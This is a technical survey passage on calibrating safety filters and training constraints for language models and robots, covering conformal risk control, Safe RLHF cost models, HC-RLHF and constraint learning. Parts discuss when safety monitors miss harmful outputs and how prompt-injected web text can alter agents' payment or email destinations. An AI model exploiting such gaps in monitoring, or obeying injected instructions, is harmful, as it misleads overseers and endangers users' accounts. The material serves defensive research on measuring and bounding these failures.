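| Rule | Misses allowed in 1,000 | Average actual miss rate | Chance that the actual rate exceeds 1% | Harmless answers blocked |
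|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.0% | 46% | about 2.0% |
| Upper confidence bound, 95% | 4 | 0.5% | 3% | about 3.6% |

The second rule blocks about 160 more of every 10,000 harmless answers. The chance of failure is 3% rather than the full 5% because misses come in whole numbers. More data narrow the gap between the rules. With 10,000 cases, the first allows 99 misses and the second 83.

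Small calibration sets can't support a 1% target. The first rule requires at least 99 harmful cases, even if the filter catches every one. The second requires at least 299, by the same calculation that reactor engineers use to arrive at 59 simulations.

### Filters without a score

Some filters return only "block" or "allow", so there is no cut-off to adjust. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), Jawad, Landeau and colleagues study filters of this kind that use a general language model following written instructions. They generate many versions of the instructions, keep those whose upper bound on missed attacks is within the target, and choose the one that passes the most harmless requests.

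Testing many versions reintroduces the selection effect, because one may pass by luck. Jawad and colleagues therefore divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among the versions. With ten versions, each must pass at 99.5% confidence, which would allow only two misses in 1,000 instead of four. A company choosing among cut-offs doesn't need this correction, because raising a cut-off can only add misses. The rule can therefore fail only if the calibration set gives a misleading count at the single cut-off where the actual miss rate reaches the target.

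The second method rewrites the instructions in response to earlier results. To avoid training on the calibration set, it limits the information the search gets from each test. Across four datasets covering attempts to hijack a model or extract information from it, the chosen instructions stayed within the target on unseen cases. They also let through more harmless requests when the target was looser.

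### Errors that calibration passes on

Both rules assume the labels are right. Suppose reviewers overlook 5% of harmful answers because the harm is subtle, and the filter misses 60% of those same answers. The company calibrates only on the other 95%, so when it believes the miss rate is 1%, the actual rate is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 3.95\%.$$

Under the stricter rule, the average would still be about 3.5%.

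The opposite mistake, labelling harmless answers as harmful, makes the filter too strict. If the 1,000 answers labelled harmful include ten harmless ones with very low scores, nine of them use up the allowed misses. The cut-off then falls to the score of the tenth, and the filter blocks other answers that are just as harmless.

Most experiments on label errors flip labels at random, which mainly produces this second effect. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this on a system that declines questions it is likely to get wrong. Flipping 1% of the labels reduced the share of questions answered by 1.9 percentage points. With 5% flipped, the system answered just over half the questions, and with 10% it answered only 8.5%, without exceeding its error limit. In *SCOPE* (2026), which calibrated language models that judge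 other models' answers, flipping 20% of the labels often left almost no judgements the system would accept.

These results are less reassuring for a safety filter than they look. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) argues that users should generally feel safe with noisy labels, but *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that such labels can make the result too strict or too lenient, depending on the errors. *IntroConformal* (2026) also found that randomly flipping labels made its system more cautious, but it warns that systematic labelling errors could make the cut-off too permissive. Reviewers and filters probably tend to overlook the same subtle harms, and random flips don't test for that.

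Labels from people keep the guarantee tied to human judgement. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a machine toxicity score against human ratings. With enough data, its guarantee holds however badly the score matches the ratings, although a poor score makes the system more expensive to run. The guarantee would no longer hold for human ratings if the machine's own scores were used as labels. The method can also limit the average harm in the worst few per cent of cases, which an overall average can hide.

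An error in the target miss rate also carries over directly to the cut-off. Suppose users can tolerate a miss rate of only 0.7%, but the company has set the target at 1%. Under conformal risk control, the chance that the filter's miss rate exceeds 0.7% is about 83%. Under the upper confidence bound it is about 17%, well above the 5% the company thinks it has accepted. More data raise both probabilities, as with any unnoticed bias.

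The target miss rate also depends on how many harmful answers reach the filter. If the assistant produces 1,000 harmful answers per 10,000, a 1% miss rate lets through ten, which matches the requirement in the running example. If users' requests change and the assistant produces 2,000, the filter lets through 20, even though it still meets its guaranteed 1% miss rate.

### Monitoring an answer as it appears

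A filter can also check an answer while the model is still writing it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a monitor that scores the output at each step and raises an alarm the first time the safety score falls below a cut-off. The monitor misses a harmful output only if the output's lowest score is at or above the cut-off, so both calibration rules apply, with the lowest score used in place of the single score.

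They tested it on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and on two collections of harmful exchanges with language models. In the main experiments they set a limit on the rate of false alarms, and both rules stayed within it. On the mathematics problems, the alarms came about halfway through the wrong solutions, earlier than with a more complicated statistical method. The less strict rule caught more errors, as expected when the limit is on false alarms.

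How much the monitor caught depended on which score it used. It caught nearly all the harmful outputs on one collection, where it used a scorer trained for that material, but fewer than 80% on the other, where it used a general-purpose filter. A score taken from the writing model's own word probabilities, which needs little computation, also did poorly on the mathematics problems. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, it caught around half of one model's wrong solutions, while a separate checking model caught over 90%.

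These results support the method but only partly answer the chat company's main question. Schirmer and colleagues calibrated the miss rate only for wrong mathematics, where it stayed within the target, though low targets caused many false alarms. They didn't test whether the same calibration keeps missed harm within a target.

### One overall limit or several

A filter that misses 1% of all harmful answers could miss a much larger share of one kind. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in AI agents that act through *tool calls*, which are structured commands to do things such as send an email or make a payment. Each call has several fields. Text from a web page may properly influence the body of an email, but it should not change the recipient or the account to be paid.

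If a type of field makes up a share $p$ of all fields, an overall limit of $\alpha$ allows a violation rate of up to $\alpha/p$ for that type. Destination fields (such as recipients and accounts) made up about 12% of the fields in the data, so an overall limit of 1% could permit violations in about 8% of them. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, the total violation rate was 2.9%, but the filter let through every destination field that an attacker had changed.

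Rahman and colleagues gave each type of field its own cut-off, chosen by conformal risk control. They used recorded runs of six language models in a test environment with four sets of tools, for banking, office work, Slack and travel. They calibrated the cut-offs on three sets and tested them on the fourth, which gave 24 combinations of model and tool set. They set a limit of 2% on the violation rate for destination fields.

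| Method | Combinations within 2% | Worst violation rate | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall limit, calibrated | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
| Fixed cut-off for each type | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| Separate limits, calibrated | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

The comparison may be slightly uneven, because the study's general setup set the limit at 10% for methods with an overall limit. But when the researchers calibrated four kinds of single cut-off to a 1% limit for destination fields, each one either exceeded the limit or made the agent nearly useless for at least one model. The case for separate limits therefore looks good. No formal guarantee applied to the unseen tools, so the 24 successes describe only what happened in these tests.

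Agents completed far fewer tasks under separate limits. In the study's main comparison, when the system rejected every flagged call, agents completed 27.4% of tasks with the overall limit and 9.9% with separate limits, compared with 35.1% without any defence. Restoring the flagged fields to trusted values instead raised the completion rate with separate limits to 25.2%. All of these figures are estimates from recordings, so they don't account for how agents would have responded to a block.

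Each type also needs enough data of its own. Passwords and other credentials appeared in at most 22 calibration fields for any model, far too few to support a 1% limit. All six models combined had about 91, enough for a limit of about 3% at 95% confidence. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with destinations and commands and certified a 1% limit for the whole group. This brings back the averaging problem, because the violation rate among credentials alone could still exceed 1%.

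The choice of denominator can also hide failures. The 2% limit counts violations as a share of all destination fields, including those nobody has tampered with. This made little difference in the tests, where attackers had targeted 85% to 94% of the fields. But if attackers tampered with only 1% of fields in ordinary use, a system with no filter would stay within the limit. Calibrating only on harmful cases, as the chat company does, avoids this problem.

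### When no useful cut-off exists

A filter that blocks everything meets any target, so the company also has to check whether a cut-off leaves the assistant usable. If harmful and harmless answers have indistinguishable scores, catching 99% of the harmful ones means blocking 99% of the harmless ones. When Rahman and colleagues removed most of the information from their detector's score, recalibration kept violations within the limit, but the filter blocked or changed 84% of the harmless fields.

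A different obstacle arises when the target concerns the share of *shown* answers that are bad, instead of the share of bad answers that get through. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much a system must then withhold. Let $\mu$ be the share of all outputs that are bad and $p$ the share that the system shows. The bad outputs it shows can make up at most $\alpha p$ of the total, and those it withholds at most $1-p$. So $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, which gives

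$$1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

If 10% of an assistant's answers are harmful and at most 1% of the answers shown to users may be harmful, even a perfect filter must withhold at least 9.1% of all answers. If half are harmful, it must withhold at least 49.5% to meet the same limit. These minimums apply however well the cut-off is calibrated, but they fall if the assistant produces a smaller share of harmful answers.

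Kotte tested calibration on extracting names and data from text, answering questions and classifying inputs, with six models and eight datasets. At targets from 5% to 20%, only 51 to 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target produced a certified cut-off, depending on the statistical bound. No certified cut-off exceeded its target in the main test. The formula also applies to harm filtering, but the low success rate doesn't carry over, because these tasks have much higher error rates than a typical chat assistant's rate of harmful answers.

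### Recalibrating after a change in use

The guarantee no longer holds when the assistant's use changes. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives results for Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, at a single setting. The filter missed 15% of a selected set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. When tested on malicious instructions aimed at tool-using agents, it missed 46% of them and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. Because the rate of wrongful blocking hardly changed, a company that relied on complaints about blocked answers would probably not have noticed that the miss rate had tripled.

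In theory, the company can bound the average miss rate by measuring how much the use has changed. If no event differs in probability between the old and new uses by more than $t$, the average miss rate is at most $\alpha + t$. This bound is rarely useful, since a difference of only 5 percentage points raises a 1% limit to 6%. Rahman and colleagues suggest recalibrating once the measured change reaches the size at which their fixed cut-offs started to exceed the limit. But the correlation between measured change and violations was 0.10 for fixed cut-offs by type and 0.19 for a single fixed cut-off, so this rule could easily miss a stale cut-off.

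Counting misses among new harmful cases is a more direct test. If the actual miss rate is still 1%, the company would expect about ten misses in 1,000 new cases, and would find 16 or more less than 5% of the time. It can treat 16 or more misses as a warning, much as reactor technicians treat an instrument that has drifted outside its as-found tolerance. If the miss rate has doubled to 2%, this check will detect the change about 84% of the time. A check on 100 cases, with the warning set at four misses, would detect it only about 14% of the time.

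To find harmful answers, reviewers have to sample answers before the filter acts, including those it later blocks. If one answer in ten is harmful, they must read about 10,000 to find 1,000 harmful ones. Labelling only the answers that users see takes less work, but Kotte proves that it can't support a general guarantee. Any method that learns only from the outputs it shows can exceed its target under some change in how the system is used, unless it shows nothing.

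When he calibrated the cut-off on one dataset and applied it to another, the share of bad outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the cut-off after each shown output still left 14 cases over the target at all seven adjustment speeds he tried, although the same technique worked well when conditions changed gradually. A monitor that also received labels for withheld outputs did not exceed the target in any of the 16 cases, because it withheld outputs whenever it could not certify them.

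Once the company has new labels, it can repeat the original calculation. In a test where Rahman and colleagues made the detector's scores noisier over nine stages, violations under a single fixed cut-off rose from 1.7% to 5.7%. With separate cut-offs recalibrated at every stage, violations stayed between 0.1% and 0.5%.

The new calibration set should come from the new use alone. If the company adds 100 new cases to 900 old ones that the filter catches easily, conformal risk control still allows nine misses in 1,000. All nine could be among the new cases, and the miss rate for the new use would then be about 9%.

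## Learning the limit from human judgments of harm

A filter acts on answers that an assistant has already produced. Developers can also build the limit into training, so that the assistant learns to give fewer harmful answers. Training requires harm scores for far more answers than people could read, so developers collect human judgments on a sample and train a second model, the *cost model*, to predict them. The limit then applies to the cost model's scores. Researchers do the same for robots, scoring whole runs instead of answers.

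### What comparisons leave open

Cost models usually learn from comparisons, in which a labeller reads two answers to the same request and picks the more harmful one. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into scores. If answers A and B have scores $C_A$ and $C_B$, it assumes that

$$P(\text{A judged more harmful than B}) = \sigma(C_A - C_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

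If A scores 1 higher than B, about 73% of labellers should pick A, and if it scores 2.2 higher, about 90% should. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the actual choices as closely as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Suppose three answers score −1, 0 and 2. Scores of 99, 100 and 102 would predict exactly the same choices, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two sets. But a limit of zero would allow two of the answers under the first set and none under the second, so comparisons alone can't determine which answers meet the limit.

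### How Safe RLHF fixes the zero

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought such limits to language models. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that score well on a model of people's preferences. Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harm separately and puts a limit on harm. Labellers first marked each answer as harmless if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and financial crime, and as harmful otherwise. They then compared pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harm.

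The harmful and harmless labels supply the missing zero. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and give it a score of zero. Labelling a real answer "harmful" then amounts to judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, which has a probability of $\sigma(C - 0) = \sigma(C)$. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C_w - C_l)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w C_w) + \log\sigma(s_l C_l)\big],$$

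where $w$ is the more harmful answer of a pair, $l$ is the other, and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. Adding a constant to every score leaves the first term unchanged but alters the second.

This also shows what zero means. Since $\sigma(0)$ is one half, an answer with a score of zero is one that half the labellers would call harmful, which is a lenient place for a limit. To allow only a share $p$ of labellers to call an answer harmful, the company would have to set the limit at $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

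| Labellers who would call the answer harmful | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | −2.2 |
| 1% | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | −6.9 |

The conversion is accurate only if the cost model is. On test data, Dai and colleagues' cost models put answers on the correct side of zero 96% of the time in the first round of training and about 85% of the time in the next two. From the second round, the researchers also penalised large scores, which pulls scores towards zero. A score of −2.2 may then correspond to fewer than 10% of labellers.

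In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five answers to one request give ten comparisons but only five labels, and ranking one harmless answer as worse than another could push the worse one's score above zero. But the formula above includes two labels for every comparison, so the weight of the labels grows as fast as the weight of the comparisons. Three harmless answers can also be ranked while all their scores stay below zero, for example at −3, −2 and −1.

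Pandit and colleagues' examples of actual errors are more convincing. Safe RLHF's cost model gave a score of 0.70, on the harmful side, to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. They blame the alarming words. They train their own cost model on labels alone, but they also label anything that could help someone do harm as unsafe, whatever the user's intent, so they change both the requirement and the way of measuring it.

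### A limit on the average score

Dai and colleagues first write the limit as a rule for every answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limit the average harm score instead. During training they alternate between updating the language model and updating a Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight given to harm. The weight rises while the average is above the limit and falls while it is below.

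The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. The −3 appears in a list of training settings, alongside the learning rates. If every answer scored −3, about 5% of labels would be "harmful". If half the answers scored −8 and the other half +2, the average would still be −3, but about 44% of labels would be "harmful". Very safe answers offset harmful ones in the average, so a limit on the average score doesn't limit the rate of harmful answers.

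Safe RLHF still greatly reduced that rate. On a set of test requests, many chosen to provoke harm, people judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds. These direct measurements don't depend on what the scores mean. The chat company's requirement is a rate, so it would need to measure that rate directly on its own users' requests, whatever limit it had used in training.

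### Testing the trained model

Safe RLHF aims for its limit but doesn't check that the finished model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a check. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

1. Divide the requests into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the model under a pessimistic limit, which requires the average score plus a margin to stay below the limit.
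3. Have the trained model answer the test requests, score the answers, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average score. If the bound is within the limit, release the model. Otherwise report "no solution found".

For $m$ test answers with average score $\bar C$ and standard deviation $S$, the bound is

$$U = \bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{S}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure and $t$ comes from Student's t distribution. Chittepu and colleagues use 4,000 test requests and a $\delta$ of 10%. If the standard deviation is 4, the standard error is about 0.06 and the bound is 0.08 above the average. With a limit of zero, the model passes if its average score is −0.08 or lower.

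The training margin is much larger. It has one term for the small batch of answers used at each step and another for the test set. Chittepu and colleagues multiply the first by 4 and the second by 2, values they found to balance safety and helpfulness well. With batches of 128 answers and the same standard deviation, the margin would be about 2.0. A model that meets the pessimistic limit should therefore pass the test easily.

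"No solution found" counts as safe by definition, because the method has released nothing. A company that gets this result may go back to its previous model, but the test provides no evidence that the previous model is safe.

In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned one that exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, that would put a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just within the permitted 10%. Every model passed the test, so the trials never showed the method rejecting one. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits from 0 to −12, with a single run of each method at each limit. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. (As printed, the algorithm's final test compares the bound with zero whatever the limit is. For a limit of −9 this would let through a model that averages −1, although the formula for the guarantee does subtract the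 limit.)

### What the test certifies

HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to a cost score with no fixed zero. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons. They deliberately drop Safe RLHF's label terms, which they say artificially raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. But those terms also fix the zero, and they describe no replacement. In their plots, they still count any answer that scores above zero as harmful.

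Without an anchor, where zero falls on the scale depends on details of training, such as the network's starting values. If training also penalises large scores, as in Safe RLHF's later rounds, the penalty is smallest when the average training answer scores zero. Passing the test would then mean roughly that the new model's answers are on average no more harmful than the training answers, and many of those might be harmful. The same doubt applies to the other four limits.

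Restoring the label terms would fix the zero, but the test would still cover only sampling error, not errors in the cost model. If the cost model scores the new model's answers 1 unit too low on average, a measured average of −0.08 passes even though the correct average is 0.92.

Such an error is likely to favour release. Training selects for answers with low scores, and some of those scores will be low only because the cost model is wrong, which is the selection effect again. Testing on fresh requests doesn't remove this bias if the same cost model scores the answers. Human labels on the test answers would remove it, apart from labelling errors, and would also let the company bound the rate of harmful answers directly.

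The better evidence for HC-RLHF comes from a separate judge, a GPT-4-class model that Chittepu and colleagues used to compare HC-RLHF's answers with Safe RLHF's on 100 new requests. The judge rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. If the two methods were equally harmful, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. Because the comparisons are relative, they don't depend on where zero is set on the harm scale, but they also can't show whether either model is safe enough.

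### When a few runs cause most of the harm

A further problem with robots is that one accident can lead to others. A robot that hits an obstacle may end up among more obstacles and keep hitting them. Most runs cause little harm but a few cause a great deal, so the distribution of harm has a heavy tail.

Li and colleagues infer both the cost and the limit from people's judgments of whole runs. As in Safe RLHF, they give a score of zero to an imagined run that is exactly at the limit. A run with score $C$ then has probability $\sigma(-C)$ of being labeled "safe". But they point out that correct labels and rankings are not enough when the limit applies to the average over many runs.

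Suppose the true limit is an average of 20 collisions per run. Nine runs in ten have 10 collisions, and the tenth has 150. The average is 24, so the robot breaches the limit. The cost model might score the safe runs −1 and the unsafe ones +3. Every run is then on the correct side of zero and in the correct order, but the average score is −0.6, so the robot appears to be within the limit. Training does little to raise the unsafe runs' scores, because a gap of 4 already predicts the right choice 98% of the time and widening it to 40 would hardly improve the fit. The learned scores therefore tend to be roughly symmetric, and they underestimate average harm.

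The proposed correction is a *dead zone* of size $\delta$ above the limit. (This $\delta$ is unrelated to the permitted chance of failure in HC-RLHF.) For a run labelled unsafe, training uses $\sigma(C - \delta)$ instead of $\sigma(C)$, which pushes the run's score about $\delta$ higher. Li and colleagues prove that, after the same number of training steps, an unsafe run scores higher with the dead zone than without it. This makes the upper tail of the scores heavier.

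The proof doesn't show that the tail has the right weight. In the example, a dead zone of 1 raises the average score only to −0.5, so the robot still passes despite breaching the limit. The dead zone must exceed 6 for the robot to be rejected. If the unsafe runs had 50 collisions instead of 150, the true average would be 14, well within the limit, but the labels and rankings would be the same. Any dead zone large enough to reject the first robot would therefore wrongly reject this one too, and the company can't tell from labels and rankings which robot it has.

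The dead zone is therefore a margin. It raises the average score by roughly $\delta$ times the share of unsafe runs, so it costs a robot with few unsafe runs very little. If labellers disagree, it also moves the zero. With $\delta = 1$, and going by the labels alone, a run scores zero when about 41% of labellers call it unsafe, instead of 50%. (Li and colleagues assume that feedback contains no errors or inconsistencies.)

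### What the benchmarks show

The method did well in simulation. The table gives the average true cost of the trained robots on three navigation tasks, over five repetitions of the training:

| Task | Limit | Training with the true costs | Bradley-Terry model with safety labels | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push a box | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
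| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The standard model exceeded the limit in two of three tasks with speed limits, while the new method kept the average cost within the limit in all three. In the box-pushing task, the average cost was 34.9 ± 3.1, so some of the five trained robots probably exceeded the limit of 35. Robots trained with the new method also did less of their task than those trained with the true costs, scoring 3.20 against 4.77 in box pushing.

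Of the values Li and colleagues tried, a dead zone of 1 gave the best results. A value of 0.1 was too small to correct the underestimate, and 2 made the robots too cautious. The researchers could see this because the benchmark provides the true costs, which a company relying on human judgments would not have. In the method's favour, the same value was best on both tasks in this comparison, although their limits differed (20 and 35).

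They also adjust the dead zone during training by labelling a small batch of the robot's latest runs and changing $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share. This accounts for the number of unsafe runs but not their severity. The adjustment would therefore treat the two robots in the collision example alike, because both have one unsafe run in ten.

New labels seem to matter as much as the dead zone. When Li and colleagues trained the cost model only on data collected beforehand, with a fixed dead zone, the average cost was 22.7 in the goal task and 37.5 in the box task, both above the limit. Only the version with new labels stayed within the limit.

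They also compared the dead zone with a simpler margin, training the standard model to a limit of 18, 15 or 10 instead of 20. This lowered the true cost but gave a worse balance between safety and performance. They argue that lowering the limit isn't practical, since the labels contain the true limit only implicitly and the right offset would need tuning for each task, but the dead zone's size needs tuning too. Their results are decent evidence that a margin on unsafe runs works better than an equal shift for all runs, but not that the method recovers the true limit.

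### What safe behaviour reveals

A system can also learn about a limit by watching people who respect it. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of drivers with different destinations and styles who all obey the same safety rules. The method describes each driver by the averages of measurable features and assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of these features. The weights and the limits are unknown.

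The main result is that any mixture of safe drivers is safe. Suppose one driver averages 2 hard brakes and 6 lane changes per trip, and another averages 6 and 2. Choosing between them with equal probability on each trip gives an average of 4 and 4. The expected harm is then midway between theirs, so it can't exceed a limit that both respect. These two drivers don't establish whether a car that averages 5 and 5 is safe. They don't establish it for 1 and 1 either, because braking too rarely could also be dangerous.

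Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of behaviours can have this guarantee, because any behaviour outside the mixtures violates at least one limit that fits all the demonstrations. The estimated limit therefore errs on the strict side if the demonstrators really were safe. It approaches the true limit only if they have varied goals and push close to the limit in pursuing them, so even a thousand cautious drivers may reveal little about how much risk is tolerable.

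In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) had earlier inferred limits from what demonstrators avoid. If someone wants the shortest route but takes a detour, the shorter routes must be forbidden. This approach can identify unsafe behaviour without anyone demonstrating it, but it requires knowing the demonstrator's goal. If the person took the detour for the view, the method would wrongly infer that a safe route was forbidden. For the chat company, answers written by its experienced support staff would show a level of harm it already accepts, which could be well below what users would tolerate.

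### When labellers disagree

On Safe RLHF's scale, the limit depends on how much people disagree. Suppose each labeller calls an answer harmful when its harm exceeds a personal cut-off. A limit of −2.2 then requires an answer to be acceptable to all but the strictest 10% of labellers. This is the percentile rule for choosing one number when requirements differ. A limit of zero requires the answer to be acceptable only to the median labeller.

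A limit of zero can therefore pass an answer that everyone in a minority group considers harmful. Suppose an answer insults a group that makes up 20% of labellers, and all of them call it harmful while nobody else does. The answer's score is about −1.4, so it passes. A limit of −2.2 would reject it, but if the group made up only 5% of labellers, the score would be −2.9 and the answer would pass under that limit too.

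Careless labels look the same in the data as real disagreement, but they make the limit of −2.2 stricter than intended. If labellers make a random mistake 5% of the time, an answer that 10% of them mark as harmful is one that only about 5.6% really consider harmful. If they make mistakes 10% of the time, only an answer that nobody considers harmful can meet the limit. As with its survey of settings, the company can separate carelessness from real disagreement by asking some people the same question twice.

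Dai and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with each other on safety 66.5% of the time. Of about 200 candidates, they kept 70, all of whom had matched the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time, and they accepted a batch of labels only if they agreed with at least 90% of a sample. Two people who each match the same key on 90% of yes-or-no questions must agree with each other on at least 80%, so the 66.5% probably refers to something harder, such as rankings. Selecting labellers and labels this way makes the labels more consistent, but it also moves the cost model's zero point towards the researchers' idea of harm. Users who are stricter than the researchers may find answers harmful that the model scores well below the limit.

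## Estimating the limit while the system is running

Surveys and labels take people's time, so a company will usually collect most of them before launch. A system could also keep estimating its limit from information that arrives while it runs. Zuo and He study this in a constrained Markov decision process with *stochastic thresholds*, where the system receives only readings of the limit that contain random noise.

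### A noisy reading at every step

Suppose a delivery robot makes ten decisions on each trip. Each decision earns up to one point of reward for progress and up to one point for safety, so a trip can earn at most 10 safety points. The robot must average at least 6 safety points per trip, but it doesn't know this limit. A higher limit would be stricter. After each decision, the robot sees its reward, its safety points and a reading of the limit, such as 4.8 or 7.1. The readings average 6 in the long run, and the robot has to work this out while making deliveries.

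Zuo and He let the limit depend on the robot's situation, its action and the step it has reached. With 10 situations, 5 actions and 10 steps, the robot keeps 500 separate averages. Each average covers a *growing window*, which at trip $t$ contains the last $\gamma t$ trips, where $\gamma$ is a fixed fraction. If $\gamma$ is one half, the robot uses the last 500 trips at trip 1,000 and the last 5,000 at trip 10,000. This drops old readings in case the limit has changed, while still using more data as time goes on.

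The robot also needs to know how far off each average could be. Zuo and He prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every average stays within a *confidence radius* $\zeta$ of the true mean throughout all $T$ trips. For a single limit the radius is

$$\zeta = \min\left\{H,\ \sqrt{\frac{4H^2\ln(SAHT/\delta)}{N}}\right\}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of situations, $A$ the number of actions, and $N$ the number of times the robot has visited that combination within the window. For 10,000 trips and a 5% chance of error, the logarithm is about 18.4. On a scale that runs only from 0 to 10, the radius is 8.6 after 100 visits and 0.86 after 10,000.

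The radius is so wide because the proof assumes only that the readings are independent and lie between 0 and 10, and because it has to cover 500 averages at 10,000 points in time. If the readings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error after 100 of them would be only 0.15.

Visits also accumulate slowly, because at each step the robot visits only one of the 50 combinations of situation and action per trip. If it spread its visits evenly, each combination would have 200 visits after 10,000 trips, and the radius would still be 6.1. Zuo and He's proofs then add the errors from the ten steps. Even if the robot had 10,000 visits to every combination on its route, ten errors of up to 0.86 could leave the limit for the whole trip uncertain by 8.6.

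### Pessimistic and optimistic limits

Zuo and He's algorithm, Stochastic Pessimistic-Optimistic Thresholding (SPOT), can add the radius to the estimate to get a *pessimistic* limit or subtract it to get an *optimistic* one. The table shows both for a simplified robot with a single limit for the whole trip. The estimate of that limit is 6, which happens to be exactly right.

| Visits | Radius | Pessimistic limit | Optimistic limit |
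|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6 | 14.6 | −2.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

The pessimistic limit works like the confidence bounds in earlier sections, with a margin that shrinks as data arrive. A developer who wants something in between can blend the two limits with a weight $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tau\,(\hat\alpha-\zeta) + (1-\tau)\,(\hat\alpha+\zeta) = \hat\alpha + (1-2\tau)\,\zeta,$$

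where $\hat\alpha$ is the estimate. A weight of one half gives the plain estimate, and a weight of one quarter keeps half the radius as a margin. Zuo and He expect their analysis to extend to such blends, but they prove results only for the two extremes.

SPOT repeats the following steps on every trip:

1. Update the estimates of reward, safety, movement between situations, and the limit.
2. Estimate the future value of each action, counting each safety point as worth $\lambda$ reward points. This $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier.
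3. Multiply the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\eta$ a small step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two equally likely actions differ in value by 2 and $\eta$ is 0.1, their probabilities become 55% and 45%.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if the estimated safety score is below the limit in use, and lower it if the score is above. Keep $\lambda$ between zero and a fixed cap.
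5. Make the trip and record the new readings.

At first, neither limit is much use to the robot. No behaviour can earn 14.6 safety points out of 10, so under the pessimistic limit the multiplier would climb to its cap. The limit would fall to 10 only after about 460 visits. Under the optimistic limit, the multiplier starts at zero and stays there while the limit is negative, so the robot ignores safety for at least its first 200 visits. Zuo and He's proof for the pessimistic case assumes that some policy can exceed the pessimistic limit by some margin, which is impossible early on in this example. The cap on the multiplier also depends on the size of that margin, so a developer who doesn't know the limit would have to guess the cap.

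SPOT estimates only the limit conservatively. It adds a bonus to the estimated safety score of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration, so it tends to overestimate how safe they are. A robot can therefore still behave unsafely under a strict limit.

### What the two theorems allow

Zuo and He measure success with two running totals. Let $V_r^{\pi_t}$ be the expected reward of the policy used on trip $t$, $V_g^{\pi_t}$ its expected safety score, $\pi^*$ the best policy that meets the limit, and $\alpha$ the mean limit. The totals are

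$$R_T(r) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_t}\big), \qquad R_T(g) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\alpha - V_g^{\pi_t}\big).$$

The first is the reward lost while learning, usually called *regret*. The second is the total shortfall in safety. One theorem covers pessimistic limits and the other optimistic limits, and both state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_T(r) \le \tilde O(\sqrt T), \qquad R_T(g) \le \tilde O(\sqrt T).$$

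Both totals grow no faster than the square root of the number of trips, ignoring the constants and logarithms that $\tilde O$ omits. Earlier algorithms achieved the same rate with a known limit. The error of an average shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$, so over $T$ trips these errors add up to about $2\sqrt T$, which is no worse than the other errors a learning system makes.

Suppose the total shortfall after $T$ trips were $10\sqrt T$ points. It would be 100 points after 100 trips, or 1 point per trip, and 1,000 points after 10,000 trips, or 0.1 per trip. The average shortfall approaches zero, but the total may keep growing for as long as the robot runs. The theorem does not rule this out, even with the pessimistic limit.

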